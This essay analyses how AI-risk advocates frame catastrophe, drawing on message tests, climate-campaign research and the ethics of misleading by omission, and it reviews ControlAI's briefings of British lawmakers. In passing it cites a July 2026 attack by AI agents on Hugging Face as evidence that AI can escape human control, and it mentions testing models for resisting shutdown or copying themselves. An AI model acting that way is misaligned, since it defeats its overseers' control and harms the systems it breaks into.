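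The party divide suggests that some opposition to data centers may express a general dislike of the AI industry, which could include worries about jobs or about who gets rich. Democratic voters are 31 points more likely than Republican voters to dislike officials who support local data centers, but the parties were only 5 points apart when the AI Policy Institute asked about mandatory safety standards. If people opposed data centers because they wanted safer AI, the two gaps should be more alike. The data center gap is closer to the 22-point gap that AP-NORC found on whether AI is developing too fast.

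Local refusals could still slow AI development if enough places refused, since companies need enormous data centers to train their most powerful models. But a company that one county turns away can try the next county or another country. Stokes warned that wind projects could end up in places with less money and political influence to resist them, and the same could happen with data centers. Companies can also seek local support by paying the neighbors' electricity bills. Many residents might then drop their objections, and the companies would train the same models there.

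## Does tying AI catastrophe to familiar concerns win support?

Many advocates expect to recruit more people through everyday concerns, usually jobs or children, than by warning of extinction. This approach helps only if the familiar message motivates people more than the warning would, and if the rules they then demand make a catastrophe less likely. A resident who stops opposing a data center once the company pays her electricity bill, for example, adds little support for preventing AI catastrophe.

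### Eighteen messages

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans on October 20 and 21, 2025, with three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health, and weapons of mass destruction. Each respondent answered 15 questions. In each, they saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling as a reason to act, for instance by signing a petition.

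Pollsters call this method maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. When people rate messages one at a time, they tend to give everything high marks, but MaxDiff makes them choose. If someone picks A as best and D as worst, the pollster knows that A beats B, C and D, and that B and C beat D, so two picks give five of the six possible comparisons. Each message appeared about 3,500 times (1,063 × 15 × 4 ÷ 18), so chance alone is unlikely to explain large differences. In the simplest scoring, a message that people called best in 35% of its appearances and worst in 15% gets +20.

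Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children, and existential risk came last. Weapons of mass destruction had modest appeal, while people picked inequality, mental health and existential risk as worst more often than as best. The three messages about children did about equally well, but one about an AI therapist lowered the score for mental health, which would otherwise have averaged zero. With only three messages per theme, the wording of one can noticeably change the theme's average.

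According to the paper's abstract, existential risk came last in every demographic group. In the detailed results, however, it came last or second to last in most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. Inequality messages did best among people aged 25 to 34, and weapons messages appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents.

MaxDiff measures only relative appeal. Respondents pick one best and one worst message in every question, so the scores average zero however persuasive the messages are. Existential risk could get 25% of readers to sign a petition and still come last if every other theme got 30%. Some theme would come first even if no message persuaded anyone. The researchers had no control group, and they did not measure whether anyone changed their mind, signed anything or voted differently.

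Weapons of mass destruction finished third, which also complicates the usual lesson. Messages about human extinction did badly, but Americans didn't reject every message about mass death, and an AI-designed virus that killed millions would be an AI catastrophe too.

Trippenbach and Scala work at the Seismic Foundation, which campaigns on AI risk. One co-author works at Blue State, a campaign agency, and another at the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They have a professional interest in finding messages that mobilize people. But they also take extinction risk seriously and write that warnings of mortal danger moved them to act, so they had no obvious reason to want those warnings to fail.

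### Death, exponential growth and personal reference

Trippenbach and colleagues give three reasons why extinction messages fail: people avoid thinking about death, misjudge exponential growth, and have trouble engaging with dangers unconnected to their own lives. They admit they have no direct experimental evidence that any of these reasons applies to AI.

The claim about death comes from terror management theory, which holds that reminders of death make people anxious, so they cling to their existing worldview. In a typical experiment, people write about their own death and then judge an essay that criticizes their country. A 2010 review of 277 experiments found a sizable average effect. But when 21 laboratories repeated a classic experiment with about 2,200 people for the Many Labs 4 project, they found no effect, even in labs advised by the theory's own researchers. Defenders of the theory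 dispute the analysis.

Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues also found in 2015, after combining 248 samples totaling about 27,000 people, that appeals to fear usually changed attitudes, intentions or behavior, especially when they told people what to do about the danger. The message test itself fits the theory poorly, because people in focus groups responded strongly to the suicides of teenagers who had used chatbots, which are also reminders of death.

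Psychologists have much better evidence that people misjudge exponential growth. Suppose an ability doubles every four months. Someone who sees it go from 1 to 2 and expects the same increase every four months will predict 10 after three years instead of 512. That could make a forecast of runaway AI sound absurd. But forecasts of large job losses also rest on rapid growth in AI's abilities, and the messages about jobs did best. The mistake can also be partly corrected. During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers raised support for social distancing by explaining how fast infections would grow.

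The third explanation relies on the self-reference effect, a well-established finding that people remember a word like "stubborn" better after deciding whether it describes them. Better memory for adjectives is weak evidence that people would demand a law. *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing a political effect, though not on AI risk. Some participants wrote, with an AI's help, about how cuts to science funding or a cyberattack on satellites would affect their own lives, while others read an expert's story on the same issue.

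Writing about themselves made both dangers feel closer to participants than reading the story did, by 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations. It also raised support for protecting satellites by 0.54 standard deviations compared with the story. Support for science funding rose by only 0.16 compared with the story, and didn't detectably rise compared with writing about something unrelated. So making a danger personal doesn't reliably change what people want the government to do.

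If lack of personal reference is the problem, advocates could also make the catastrophe itself more personal, without switching the subject to jobs. In an experiment described in *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid*, 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia each read a story about AI risks. All the stories raised concern, but stories about an individual victim raised it more than statistics did.

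### Catastrophe stories and present harms

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) changed people's beliefs with five headlines, so Trippenbach and colleagues go too far when they suggest that much of the population may be constitutionally unable to engage with extinction messages. Hoes and Gilardi ran three preregistered experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, mostly Americans. Some participants read headlines about AI as an existential threat, others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read none.

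The existential headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in one experiment and 0.25 in another. On a ten-point scale, the increase was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple tests. People who read these headlines still thought AI was more likely to cause present harms, such as bias, misinformation and job losses, than a catastrophe.

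Hoes and Gilardi mainly wanted to know whether talk of extinction distracts people from those present harms, and they found no consistent sign that it does. In one experiment, people who had read the existential headlines thought present harms would matter less, by 0.42 points out of ten, but this result was borderline and did not recur in a later experiment with 4,800 people.

An advocate can therefore probably mention extinction without making people care less about chatbots or jobs. The same may not be true of legislators, because a committee has limited days for hearings. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, notes that Hoes and Gilardi's result leaves open whether funders and regulators get distracted.

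### From appeal to action

Support for AI rules is already high, so tying AI catastrophe to familiar concerns can raise it only a little. Advocates lack people who will act on that support, and a message that people call compelling may not persuade anyone to act.

In late 2024, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues randomly assigned 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy to read either a fictional politician's statement about AI and automation or no statement (*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, 2026). One version of the statement warned of lost jobs and worse working conditions and promised to protect workers. This version raised the share who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 percentage points, from about 64%, but had no detectable effect on willingness to sign a petition. When the researchers questioned 2,991 of the respondents again about two months later,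 its effect on policy views had disappeared.

Across all groups, about 43% of respondents said they would sign one of three petitions on Change.org, but about 3% did. Part of that gap comes from the survey's design, since respondents got the link only at the end. Even so, the gap is a reason to be cautious about any test that asks people which message would make them act. Testing real action requires large samples. If a message raised signing from 3% to 4%, a researcher would need roughly 5,000 people in each group to detect the increase reliably, so testing 18 messages would take about 100,000.

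*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay on LessWrong, describes a March 2026 trial by Social Change Lab, a British organization that studies protest movements. The lab had 3,467 British adults read about different AI harms, then scored each harm by how willing it made people to act. Environmental damage scored 100, job losses 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action.

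Environmental damage's top score of exactly 100 suggests that the lab rescaled its results, which can make small differences look large, so extinction's score of 14 doesn't mean that it mobilized a seventh as many people. The lab also isn't neutral. In its Manifund funding proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, it planned to advise AI advocacy groups and listed the Climate Emergency Fund among its recent funders. But it registered its plans before the trial, and its result on extinction matches that of Trippenbach and colleagues, who used a different method in a different country.

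The two teams got different results for jobs, which ranked first in the American test but in the middle in the British one. Trippenbach and colleagues found a possible reason in their focus groups, where participants cared a great deal about their jobs but thought it was up to them to retrain. Trippenbach's team did not test an environmental theme.

Leading with the environment has its own drawback, because AI companies can respond by citing AI's environmental benefits. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) showed some of their 2,142 American participants messages about these benefits. The messages lowered support for regulation and raised support for subsidizing AI adoption.

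### Lessons from climate campaigns

Climate campaigners have tried reframing for much longer, often by presenting global warming as a threat to health or national security. In 2021 Jacob Rode and colleagues combined 76 American experiments, with about 76,000 participants, that tried to change views on climate change by many methods. The average effect was small, at 0.08 standard deviations, enough to move a typical person from the 50th percentile of concern to about the 53rd. Views on policy moved less than belief in climate change did.

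Results for particular frames are mixed. Thomas Bernauer and Liam McGrath found in 2016 that reading about climate policy's benefits for health, the economy or communities did not raise Americans' support for it any more than reading about the climate did. A 2022 experiment in five countries by Niheer Dasandi and colleagues had more encouraging results for the health frame. The security frame looks riskier. In a 2012 study of Americans by Teresa Myers and colleagues, it seemed to anger people who already doubted climate change, while the health frame tended to make readers hopeful.

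The best message also depends on what campaigners want people to do. *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* (Sinclair, Mann and Falk, 2025) compared 17 approaches on 7,624 people and found that those stressing social relevance did most to get people to share news articles. Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues tried 11 approaches on about 59,000 people in 63 countries. Gloomy news increased sharing the most, by about 12%. Writing a letter to someone in a future generation increased policy support the most, but by less than 3%. None of the 11 approaches got people to do more of a tedious task that funded tree planting, and several made them do less.

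If these findings apply to AI, reframing would probably change policy support by a few points at most. The message that does best in a test may not be the best at getting people to call a senator. Appeals to distant stakes won't necessarily fail, since a letter to a future generation did better than the alternatives.

### Chatbot age limits or tests for loss of control?

Even a message that gets people to act may lead to a law that does nothing about catastrophe. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that action on familiar concerns will also help prevent catastrophe. They think separate worries about AI could merge, as worries about air, wildlife and energy eventually merged into environmental policy. After a teenager's suicide, for instance, legislators might require safety tests before release, independent audits, legal liability and whistleblower protections, all of which could later help against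 catastrophe. But the researchers concede that legislators might stop at age limits for chatbots, which could satisfy the public without giving regulators any new expertise.

In 2025, California passed separate laws on familiar and catastrophic AI risks. Its law on companion chatbots requires companies to have a procedure for users who mention suicide and to regularly remind minors that they are talking to a machine. Its law on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, requires developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. The frontier law grew out of a stronger bill that the governor had vetoed a year earlier. There is little sign that concern about children's safety led to it, though that concern doesn't seem to have blocked it either.

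The LessWrong essay offers Britain's Online Safety Act as a better precedent. The death of Molly Russell, a 14-year-old who had seen material about self-harm on social media, gave the campaign for the act much of its force. The act covers far more than self-harm, and the government has since extended it to AI chatbots. But the additions the essay describes concern what people see or share online. An official who checks what a chatbot tells children has no particular reason to examine whether an unreleased model can copy itself to another computer.

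Whether a law prompted by familiar harms also addresses catastrophic risk depends largely on whether it sets a fixed rule or gives regulators a power they can extend. A company can obey an age limit on one product without changing how it trains or controls its best model. If legislators instead let an agency require any safety test before release, the agency could start by testing whether a model encourages suicide and later add a test of whether it resists shutdown. Voters angry about chatbots might accept either law, so the choice falls largely to the people who draft it. Illinois's 2026 law has this flexibility because it requires annual independent audits of frontier developers, and auditors can look for new dangers as they appear.

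Concern about jobs probably does less to build support for preventing AI catastrophe. It leads naturally to retraining, unemployment benefits or a tax on robots, none of which makes a dangerous model safer. In the experiment by Battiston and colleagues, the warning about jobs raised support for regulation, redistribution and education by about as much as the optimistic statement did. In *Rage Against the Machine?* (2024), Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia had some of 1,041 working-age British adults use generative AI. Those who did came to like it more and felt no greater risk to their own jobs, yet they became more supportive of progressive social policy.

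Battiston and colleagues, however, cite an experiment in which workers watched videos of AI doing the main task of their own occupation. The videos affected support for AI regulation and automation taxes but not for redistribution. Workers who see a model do their job may want to restrict it as well as insure themselves against it. But such restrictions would most likely limit where employers may use AI, while the worst dangers could come from a model that a company is still testing internally.

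### After the Hugging Face attack

The message test predates most of the evidence that AI agents can escape human control outside a laboratory. Trippenbach and colleagues argued that vivid examples make a risk seem more likely. If they are right, the AI agents' attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 should have made warnings of catastrophe more persuasive.

The messaging firm Engagious saw signs of this soon afterward. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in July and August in which people turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened to a script. In July the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August the script described the Hugging Face attack instead, which most participants had never heard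 of, and both groups took catastrophe far more seriously. This result is promising but tentative, because the firm also changed other parts of the script and spoke to different people, and focus groups are too small to measure an effect.

Polls also support this. The trend in concern about loss of control was unclear before 2026. Trippenbach and colleagues described concern as steady at around 60%, while the LessWrong essay cites a drop from 67% to 36% in two years. By June 2026, loss of control was among the most common fears in the 15-country poll that Zhang and Johnson described.

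Extinction is probably still a poor way to open. It came last in Britain in March 2026, when concern was already rising, and hearing that an AI system broke into other companies' computers is different from hearing that everyone will die. But the advice to avoid catastrophe altogether now rests on old evidence. Engagious recommends starting with present problems such as jobs and children, then describing the Hugging Face attack, then raising catastrophe, and ending with specific rules. That order uses familiar concerns without hiding the larger one, so it is also easier to defend as honest.

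How much an advocate should talk about catastrophe depends on the policy. People in the July groups backed all six policies they heard about, including reports of dangerous incidents and a way to shut AI down in a crisis, whether or not they feared catastrophe. An advocate for incident reports can therefore win over a parent by talking about the harm chatbots could do to her child. That argument won't persuade her to support halting the training of more powerful models, because she could reasonably answer that an age limit would protect her child with much less disruption.

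## When does such reframing mislead people?

A parent who backs incident reports to protect a child may never learn that the advocate behind the campaign mainly fears human extinction. Whether the parent was misled depends on what the advocate said and left out.

### One advocate, four practices

Suppose an advocate thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction. She also thinks that chatbots have badly harmed some children, though very few. She wants a father to sign a petition for a law that would make companies test AI models before release, and she could ask him in four ways.

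| What she does | What she tells the father | What he may wrongly believe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mentions one true concern first | Chatbots have harmed some children, and tests could prevent more harm | Nothing |
| Stresses a harm she thinks minor | The story of one teenager's suicide, in detail | Such deaths are common |
| Implies that this harm is her main reason | "I'm here because no parent should go through that" | She is campaigning mainly for children |
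| States something she disbelieves | "This is only about children" | The campaign has no wider aim |

Someone who opens with chatbots deceives nobody if she believes what she says, because she can't give every reason in a two-minute conversation. She could also talk about chatbots at length if she thought the harm they cause was serious in itself, even though it is smaller than extinction.

The advocate deceives the father if she dwells on a kind of death she considers very rare and lets him conclude that his daughter is in serious danger. Trippenbach and colleagues come close to recommending this. They discuss Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian whose parents sued OpenAI after his suicide, and note that a case like his can make people think these deaths are more common than they are. Yet they consider such stories useful "regardless of how common they may be". The advocate could prevent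 the mistake by adding that these cases seem to be rare.

She deceives him about the campaign's purpose if she implies that children are her main reason, and she lies if she says the campaign is only about children.

### Misleading without lying

The philosopher Jennifer Saul distinguishes lies from true statements meant to create a false belief. *Lying, Misleading, and Negligent Falsehood* (Saul 2021) gives the example of someone who wants to pass as an expert on statistics and truthfully mentions having appeared on a United Nations statistics panel. The advocate's "I'm here because no parent should go through that" works the same way. She is giving one of her reasons, but she expects the father to take it for the main one.

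Many people think misleading is less bad than lying because the listener draws the false conclusion himself. Saul disagrees in her book *Lying, Misleading, and What Is Said*, according to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. She argues that a mugger is no less guilty when his victim has carelessly walked through a dangerous area with a bulging wallet. The reviewer objects that a misled listener has to form the false belief, while a mugging victim needn't do anything. That seems a weak defense for the advocate, who chose her words so that an ordinary parent would draw the false conclusion.

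She might instead say nothing about her motives. *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?* (Breakey, 2023) describes a wrong that someone can commit without saying anything false or misleading. The speaker argues sincerely for a conclusion but deliberately leaves out a true fact because the listener might count it against that conclusion, and the listener has no strong reason to expect the omission. The advocate does this if she keeps quiet about extinction because she fears the father would put down the pen.

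Breakey allows several exceptions. Putting the strongest points first is not manipulation, and neither is leaving something out for lack of time, though that excuse is weaker for a long report or a year of newsletters. Nor is it manipulation when salespeople and politicians give one side, because people expect it of them. The father can guess what else the advocate thinks if her badge names a group that campaigns against extinction, but not if she introduces herself as a worried neighbor.

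She would count as manipulative less often under the political theorist Robert Goodin's definition, which requires that influence be deceptive and also move people away from what they would otherwise have chosen (Noggle 2021, *Manipulation in Politics*). A father who would have signed anyway has not been manipulated in this sense, even if he is wrong about her motives. But Noggle points out that influence can seem manipulative without any deception, as when a campaign plays on fear. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* likewise lists heightening a fear someone already has as a manipulative tactic. An advocate who frightens parents by citing a suicide can therefore treat them badly even if she is open about her concern with extinction.

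### The case for starting with shared concerns

The harms to children are real. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports that 72% of American teenagers have used an AI companion, and one in three has confided something serious to an AI instead of a person. A campaign that gets companies to test these products does some good even if AI never threatens anyone's survival.

Allies don't need the same motives either. A union may support a higher minimum wage to help its members and a church may support it to help the poor, without either deceiving the other. One commenter on the essay thinks extinction risk is "massively overblown" and would not join a movement only about that, but would join one about harms that are already visible. Someone like this can work with the advocate while knowing what she believes.

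Some defenders of reframing appeal to public reason, the idea that citizens should justify laws with reasons others can accept whatever their religion or philosophy. Protecting children is such a reason, but so is preventing extinction, since people of every faith want their families to survive. Public reason therefore gives an advocate no grounds for concealing her fear of extinction. John Rawls, the philosopher most associated with the idea, also let people argue from premises they don't hold, as when an atheist argues from Christian teaching, provided they say openly that they are doing so.

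### Hidden purposes and temporary allies

The strongest objection is that such reframing can undermine consent. Noggle notes that manipulation seems to undermine the consent that makes democratic government legitimate, and one of his examples is a candidate who conceals that he will support a policy most voters oppose. Suppose the father's petition helps pass a law that lets an agency require any test and block any model that fails. If the agency blocks a model his employer was counting on two years later because the model resisted shutdown, he could fairly say that he never asked for models to be blocked for that reason.

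The advocate might answer that the text of the law was public and legislators voted for it. This is a good answer for an age limit, which has the same effect whatever its supporters' motives were. It is weaker for a flexible testing law, because officials will consider the law's purpose when deciding what to test for. Advocates therefore have the most reason to be open about their motives when they ask for a flexible law.

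Breakey concedes that manipulation might be justified in rare, urgent, high-stakes cases, and an advocate worried about extinction will be sure that AI is one of them. But Breakey also warns that people tend to overrate their own judgment, and the advocate's opponents could claim the same exception. Someone who thinks that slowing AI would lead to millions of deaths by delaying new medicines could use it to justify hiding evidence of danger.

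Concealing the concern about extinction also tends to produce temporary supporters. Character.AI, a chatbot company that faced lawsuits over teenagers' deaths, has barred under-18s from open-ended chat. If every company did the same, the father would have what he wanted and might leave. Politicians can exploit this too. Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* (2026) describes a plan from President Trump in March 2026 that made some gestures toward child safety while seeking to override state AI rules. Open coalitions also lose members who get what they wanted, but a father who has accepted the case about extinction has a reason to stay.

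### Plain talk or nearer harms

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is the best-known defender of plain talk. In its 2024 communications strategy, MIRI said it wanted major powers to halt frontier AI development worldwide, and that legislators would do so only if they understood that the technology would otherwise kill everyone. It also said that many people at other organizations agree in private but give a "watered-down version" in public, and that audiences know when someone is manipulating them. MIRI's *Communications in Hard Mode* turns this into rules for its staff, who should not conceal their intentions, use arguments they know to be weak, or ask for a small policy as a step toward the one they want.

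In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Nate Soares, MIRI's president, applied this view to SB 1047, the California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. He had advised its drafters to be much more explicit about extinction. After the veto, one of them concluded that the bill had been slightly too controversial and might have passed if they had softened it further. Soares concluded that politicians had mistaken it for ordinary industry regulation, and that asking for annual reports to prevent everyone's death looks "fishy". He admits that the veto fits both explanations.

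His other evidence is the praise he and Eliezer Yudkowsky received for their book before it came out. Of about seven national security professionals they approached, five praised it strongly. That is more than one might expect for such a blunt book, but most elected officials declined to comment, and members of Congress who praised it privately would not do so in public. Praising a book is also a much smaller commitment than voting to halt AI.

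*The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community* (Alfour, 2026) reports that Alfour's group, ControlAI, briefed more than 150 British lawmakers in little over a year, and that 112 backed its campaign, which openly discusses extinction. People had advised the group to stick to "current issues". Nobody knows how many lawmakers would have backed the campaign after a briefing on those issues alone, but the result makes it hard to argue that politicians stop listening when someone mentions extinction.

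Alfour had already attacked tactical silence in an essay with Connor Leahy, a founder of the AI company Conjecture. They described people who want AI progress to stop but think this is infeasible. These people advocate something milder and avoid outright lies, but are "tactical" about revealing their beliefs.

Most people who recommend starting with nearer harms don't recommend hiding anything. Trippenbach and colleagues want campaigners to present each harm as evidence that AI needs broader governance. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* describes the nearer harm as an entry point to "a fuller, more informed picture". But neither says when the father should hear about extinction, and a campaign that keeps postponing the subject ends up concealing it.

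Some allies' beliefs are also false, and an advocate may be tempted not to correct them. Masley, a blogger who worries about advanced AI, has spent much of his time correcting what he considers myths about data centers and the environment. People ask him why he doesn't nod along for the sake of AI safety. He thinks anger at data centers is a good opportunity to get more people to think seriously about AI, but doubts that the anger alone will do much for safety. An advocate who nodded along to a claim about water use that she knew was false would mislead people almost as surely as if she had made it herself.

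### Schneider's "double ethical bind"

Climate scientists faced a similar problem in the 1980s. Stephen Schneider, a climatologist who wanted action on global warming, told *Discover* magazine in 1989 that scientists must tell the whole truth, with every caveat, but are also human beings who want to prevent a disaster. Preventing it, he said, required public support, and therefore media coverage. "So we have to offer up scary scenarios," he continued, and make little mention of doubts. He called this conflict a double ethical bind and said each scientist had to find a balance between being effective and being honest. "I hope that means being both," he said.

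Critics often quoted Schneider's remark about scary scenarios without the hope he expressed at the end. ClimateSight's *The Schneider Quote* (2009) describes a *Detroit News* editorial that quoted the passage selectively. In 1996 the economist Julian Simon attributed to Schneider a sentence he had never said, which claimed that scientists should consider "stretching the truth". Simon told the editor about the error after the issue had gone to press. Schneider (1996) replied that he had been condemning a media system that leaves no room for caveats, and that he had campaigned against the idea that the ends justify the means.

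When Crooked Timber's *Google and the quote doctors* (2005) restored the missing words to the quotation, the first commenter saw no substantial difference and thought the original still appeared to support unethical behavior. The critics have a point about the words "we have to", which describe leaving out doubts as something scientists must do. But Schneider's other writing supports his own account. In *The Greenhouse Effect and the U.S. Summer of 1988*, published a year before the interview, Schneider (1988) worried that scientists would lose credibility if the press blamed one hot summer on global warming and the next was cold.

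One remedy he proposed was to use metaphors that convey both urgency and uncertainty, such as loaded dice. Greenhouse gases replace some of the cold faces with hot ones, so hot summers become more likely, but nobody can tell from a single throw whether the dice are loaded. Another was to publish at several lengths, from short editorials to books, so that anyone who heard the short version could look up the caveats.

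Schneider's remedies still suit the advocate, although she is tempted to understate her alarm and he was tempted to overstate his certainty. Her leaflet can be about chatbots if she briefly mentions in it that her group also works to prevent extinction and tells readers where to find the group's full case. In the 1988 editorial, Schneider also wrote that anyone promoting a view of the world should first openly admit what it is.

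### The price of being found out

Experiments suggest that open advocacy reduces trust very little. In 2017 John Kotcher and colleagues showed 1,235 Americans a Facebook post by a fictional climate scientist. Some versions reported a finding, and others urged action, such as limits on carbon emissions from coal plants. Only the version that called for more nuclear power made him less credible. Admitting doubt also seems to do little harm. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues found in 2020 that giving a range around a number only slightly reduced trust in the number and its source.

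Hidden motives do more damage than open ones once people discover them. In a 2007 experiment, Michael Pfau and colleagues showed people messages from front groups, whose names conceal the companies behind them. The messages worked at first, but when the researchers exposed the groups, the gains disappeared and people thought worse of the companies. Mark Forehand and Sonya Grier found in 2003 that people judged a company most harshly when it obviously stood to gain from a good cause but claimed to be acting purely for the public, apparently more because of the false claim than the self-interest.

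These companies wanted money, and a father might more easily forgive an advocate whose hidden motive was to save his life. None of the experiments tested AI campaigners, so we don't know how large a penalty they would face. The penalty may also depend on the audience's politics. In 2009 someone published hacked emails in which climate scientists seemed to discuss hiding inconvenient data. Inquiries cleared them of fabrication but criticized their lack of openness. Anthony Leiserowitz and colleagues found that the affair reduced trust in scientists mainly among conservatives and people with strongly individualistic views. AI advocates who want to keep the support of both parties need to avoid a similar loss of trust.

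Opponents are already looking for hidden agendas. Fortune (2025) reported in November that David Sacks, who was advising the White House on AI, had dismissed Open Philanthropy's funding as "propaganda money". In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, the AI researcher Andrew Ng (2026) says he respects people who sincerely fear extinction, though he deeply disagrees with them. He attacks organizations that survey the public to find whatever message will turn it against AI. Ng opposes most of the rules these groups want and would probably criticize them anyway, but a candid campaign could answer his charge of insincerity.

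### Would the listener object?

Under the "sunlight test" that Breakey suggests, a tactic fails if it works only while the listener doesn't understand it. The advocate can apply the test by imagining that the father learns all her reasons that evening. He may think her fear of extinction is silly, but that is only a disagreement. The tactic fails if he would object that she should have told him before he signed.

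If she opened with chatbots and mentioned her larger fear, he has nothing to complain about. If she ran out of time and the petition asked only for chatbot tests, he probably wouldn't mind. He could fairly object if she had posed as a single-issue campaigner for children, or if his signature had helped create a power to halt AI development.

A campaigner is likely to guess in her own favor about whether people would still sign if they knew her group's motive, so she should ask them. Her group could give half of a random sample its usual leaflet, and the other half the same leaflet with an added sentence: "We also support this law because we think advanced AI could cause human extinction." If 30% sign the first version and 28% the second, disclosing the motive loses the campaign very few signatures. If only 10% sign the second, about two-thirds of the usual signatures depend on people not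 knowing what the campaign is for, and the group should not present those signatures to a legislator as support.

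## What else can advocates do about the gap?

If an advocate finds that most of her signatures depend on parents not knowing her motive, she could take her full case to legislators instead. She could also try to persuade the public to worry more about catastrophe, or ask a panel of ordinary citizens to weigh it. Or she could look for measures that voters would accept anyway, without trying to change the public's ranking.

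### Briefing British lawmakers

ControlAI, the campaign group that talks openly to lawmakers about extinction, had no contacts in the British Parliament when it started in 2024. Its advisers sent unsolicited emails, explained the danger in 45-minute meetings, and asked each lawmaker to sign its *Campaign Statement*. Signatories note that leading scientists and AI executives have called extinction risk a global priority. They warn that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security, and ask the government to deliver the binding rules it promised.

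García Martínez reports in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that parliamentary staff predicted nobody would sign a statement containing the word "extinction". By May 2026, 125 lawmakers had signed, 93 of them at Westminster and the rest in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. About half of the lawmakers who took a meeting and were not already supporters went on to sign, though they were probably easier to persuade than lawmakers who never replied.

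These totals come from lgonza, in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, a comparison with eight other British campaigns that puts ControlAI among the fastest. Its writers belong to a group that works with ControlAI, as they acknowledge. The result is less flattering if we count only members of the House of Commons (MPs):

| Campaign | MPs who signed | Time | MPs per month | Staff working on Parliament |
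| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ControlAI | About 46 | 16 months | 2.9 | About 3 |
| Zero Hour (climate and nature bill) | 192 | 5.5 years | 2.9 | 1–2 |
| People's Pledge (EU referendum) | 87 | 12 months | 7.3 | 3–5 |
| Big Ask (climate law) | 412 | 3.5 years | 9.8 | 10–20 |

ControlAI's pace falls to 2.3 MPs a month if measured from September 2024, when García Martínez began the briefings. On the other hand, few MPs had heard of superintelligence, while Parliament had already declared a climate emergency when Zero Hour began. And the Big Ask's 412 MPs had only signed a parliamentary motion, which is easy for an MP to do.

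The Big Ask depended on public attention. About 200,000 people wrote to their MPs, and the government announced a climate bill 18 months after the launch. ControlAI has relied on voters much less. It credits its support partly to thousands of messages from the public, but lgonza estimates that more than 10,000 emails from British subscribers produced only 5 to 10 signatures.

Still, the briefings used public opinion. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez (2025) observes that lawmakers engage more with an issue when they see that it matters to their constituents, so she brought press articles and a YouGov poll in which 87% of Britons wanted developers to prove their systems safe before release. High public support for the policy seems to have made up for the issue's low salience, at least when she was asking lawmakers only for a signature.

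The signatures have not yet led to a law. In March 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed an amendment that would let ministers shut down data centers or AI systems in an emergency, and 11 MPs co-sponsored it. In September he introduced a bill that ControlAI had drafted to ban superintelligence, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. More than 70 MPs and peers urged the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back it, but the government declined (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Individual members' bills rarely pass without government support.

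Legislators persuaded by one briefing may also change position after the next, especially if voters aren't paying attention. When ControlAI started, the American congressman Ted Lieu was the only sitting legislator anywhere who had signed a statement on extinction risk, lgonza reports. Lieu had once said that advanced AI left him "freaked out". A year later he wanted to know exactly what the threat was before he would legislate, according to *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand*, a Politico report. Jay Obernolte, who had spent months talking with IBM and its allies, said then that more of his colleagues were questioning the danger. He has since co-written the draft that would override state AI laws for three years.

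Persuading elected lawmakers openly is compatible with the legitimacy constraint, since they can refuse and voters can remove them. Unequal access is a bigger concern, but ControlAI has less access than AI companies do. From late 2024 through 2025, British ministers held at least 530 meetings about AI with companies and their allies, and about one with ControlAI. The signatures do little to meet the evidential constraint. García Martínez found that 80 to 85% of the lawmakers she first briefed were only somewhat familiar with AI, so their agreement adds little to the judgment of the experts she cited. The practical constraint remains for any measure that voters would notice, because a lawmaker who has accepted the argument still has to defend the measure's downsides at the next election.

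### Burnham's call for human control

Burnham did not mention AI in a major speech shortly before he became prime minister in the summer of 2026, as the University of Salford's *Manchesterism is the missing piece of a national AI policy* (2026) points out. On November 30 he told a committee of MPs that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, and called on all countries to agree that humans must always keep control of it.

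In a letter on September 11, ControlAI's supporters urged Burnham to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to seek an international agreement. Twelve days later he promised to use the presidency to champion global AI rules (Koopman (2026), in *UK to champion global AI rulebook during G20 presidency*). On November 19 Ben Lake, who had signed ControlAI's statement, led the first debate on regulating advanced AI in the Commons chamber, according to Davies (2026), in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*.

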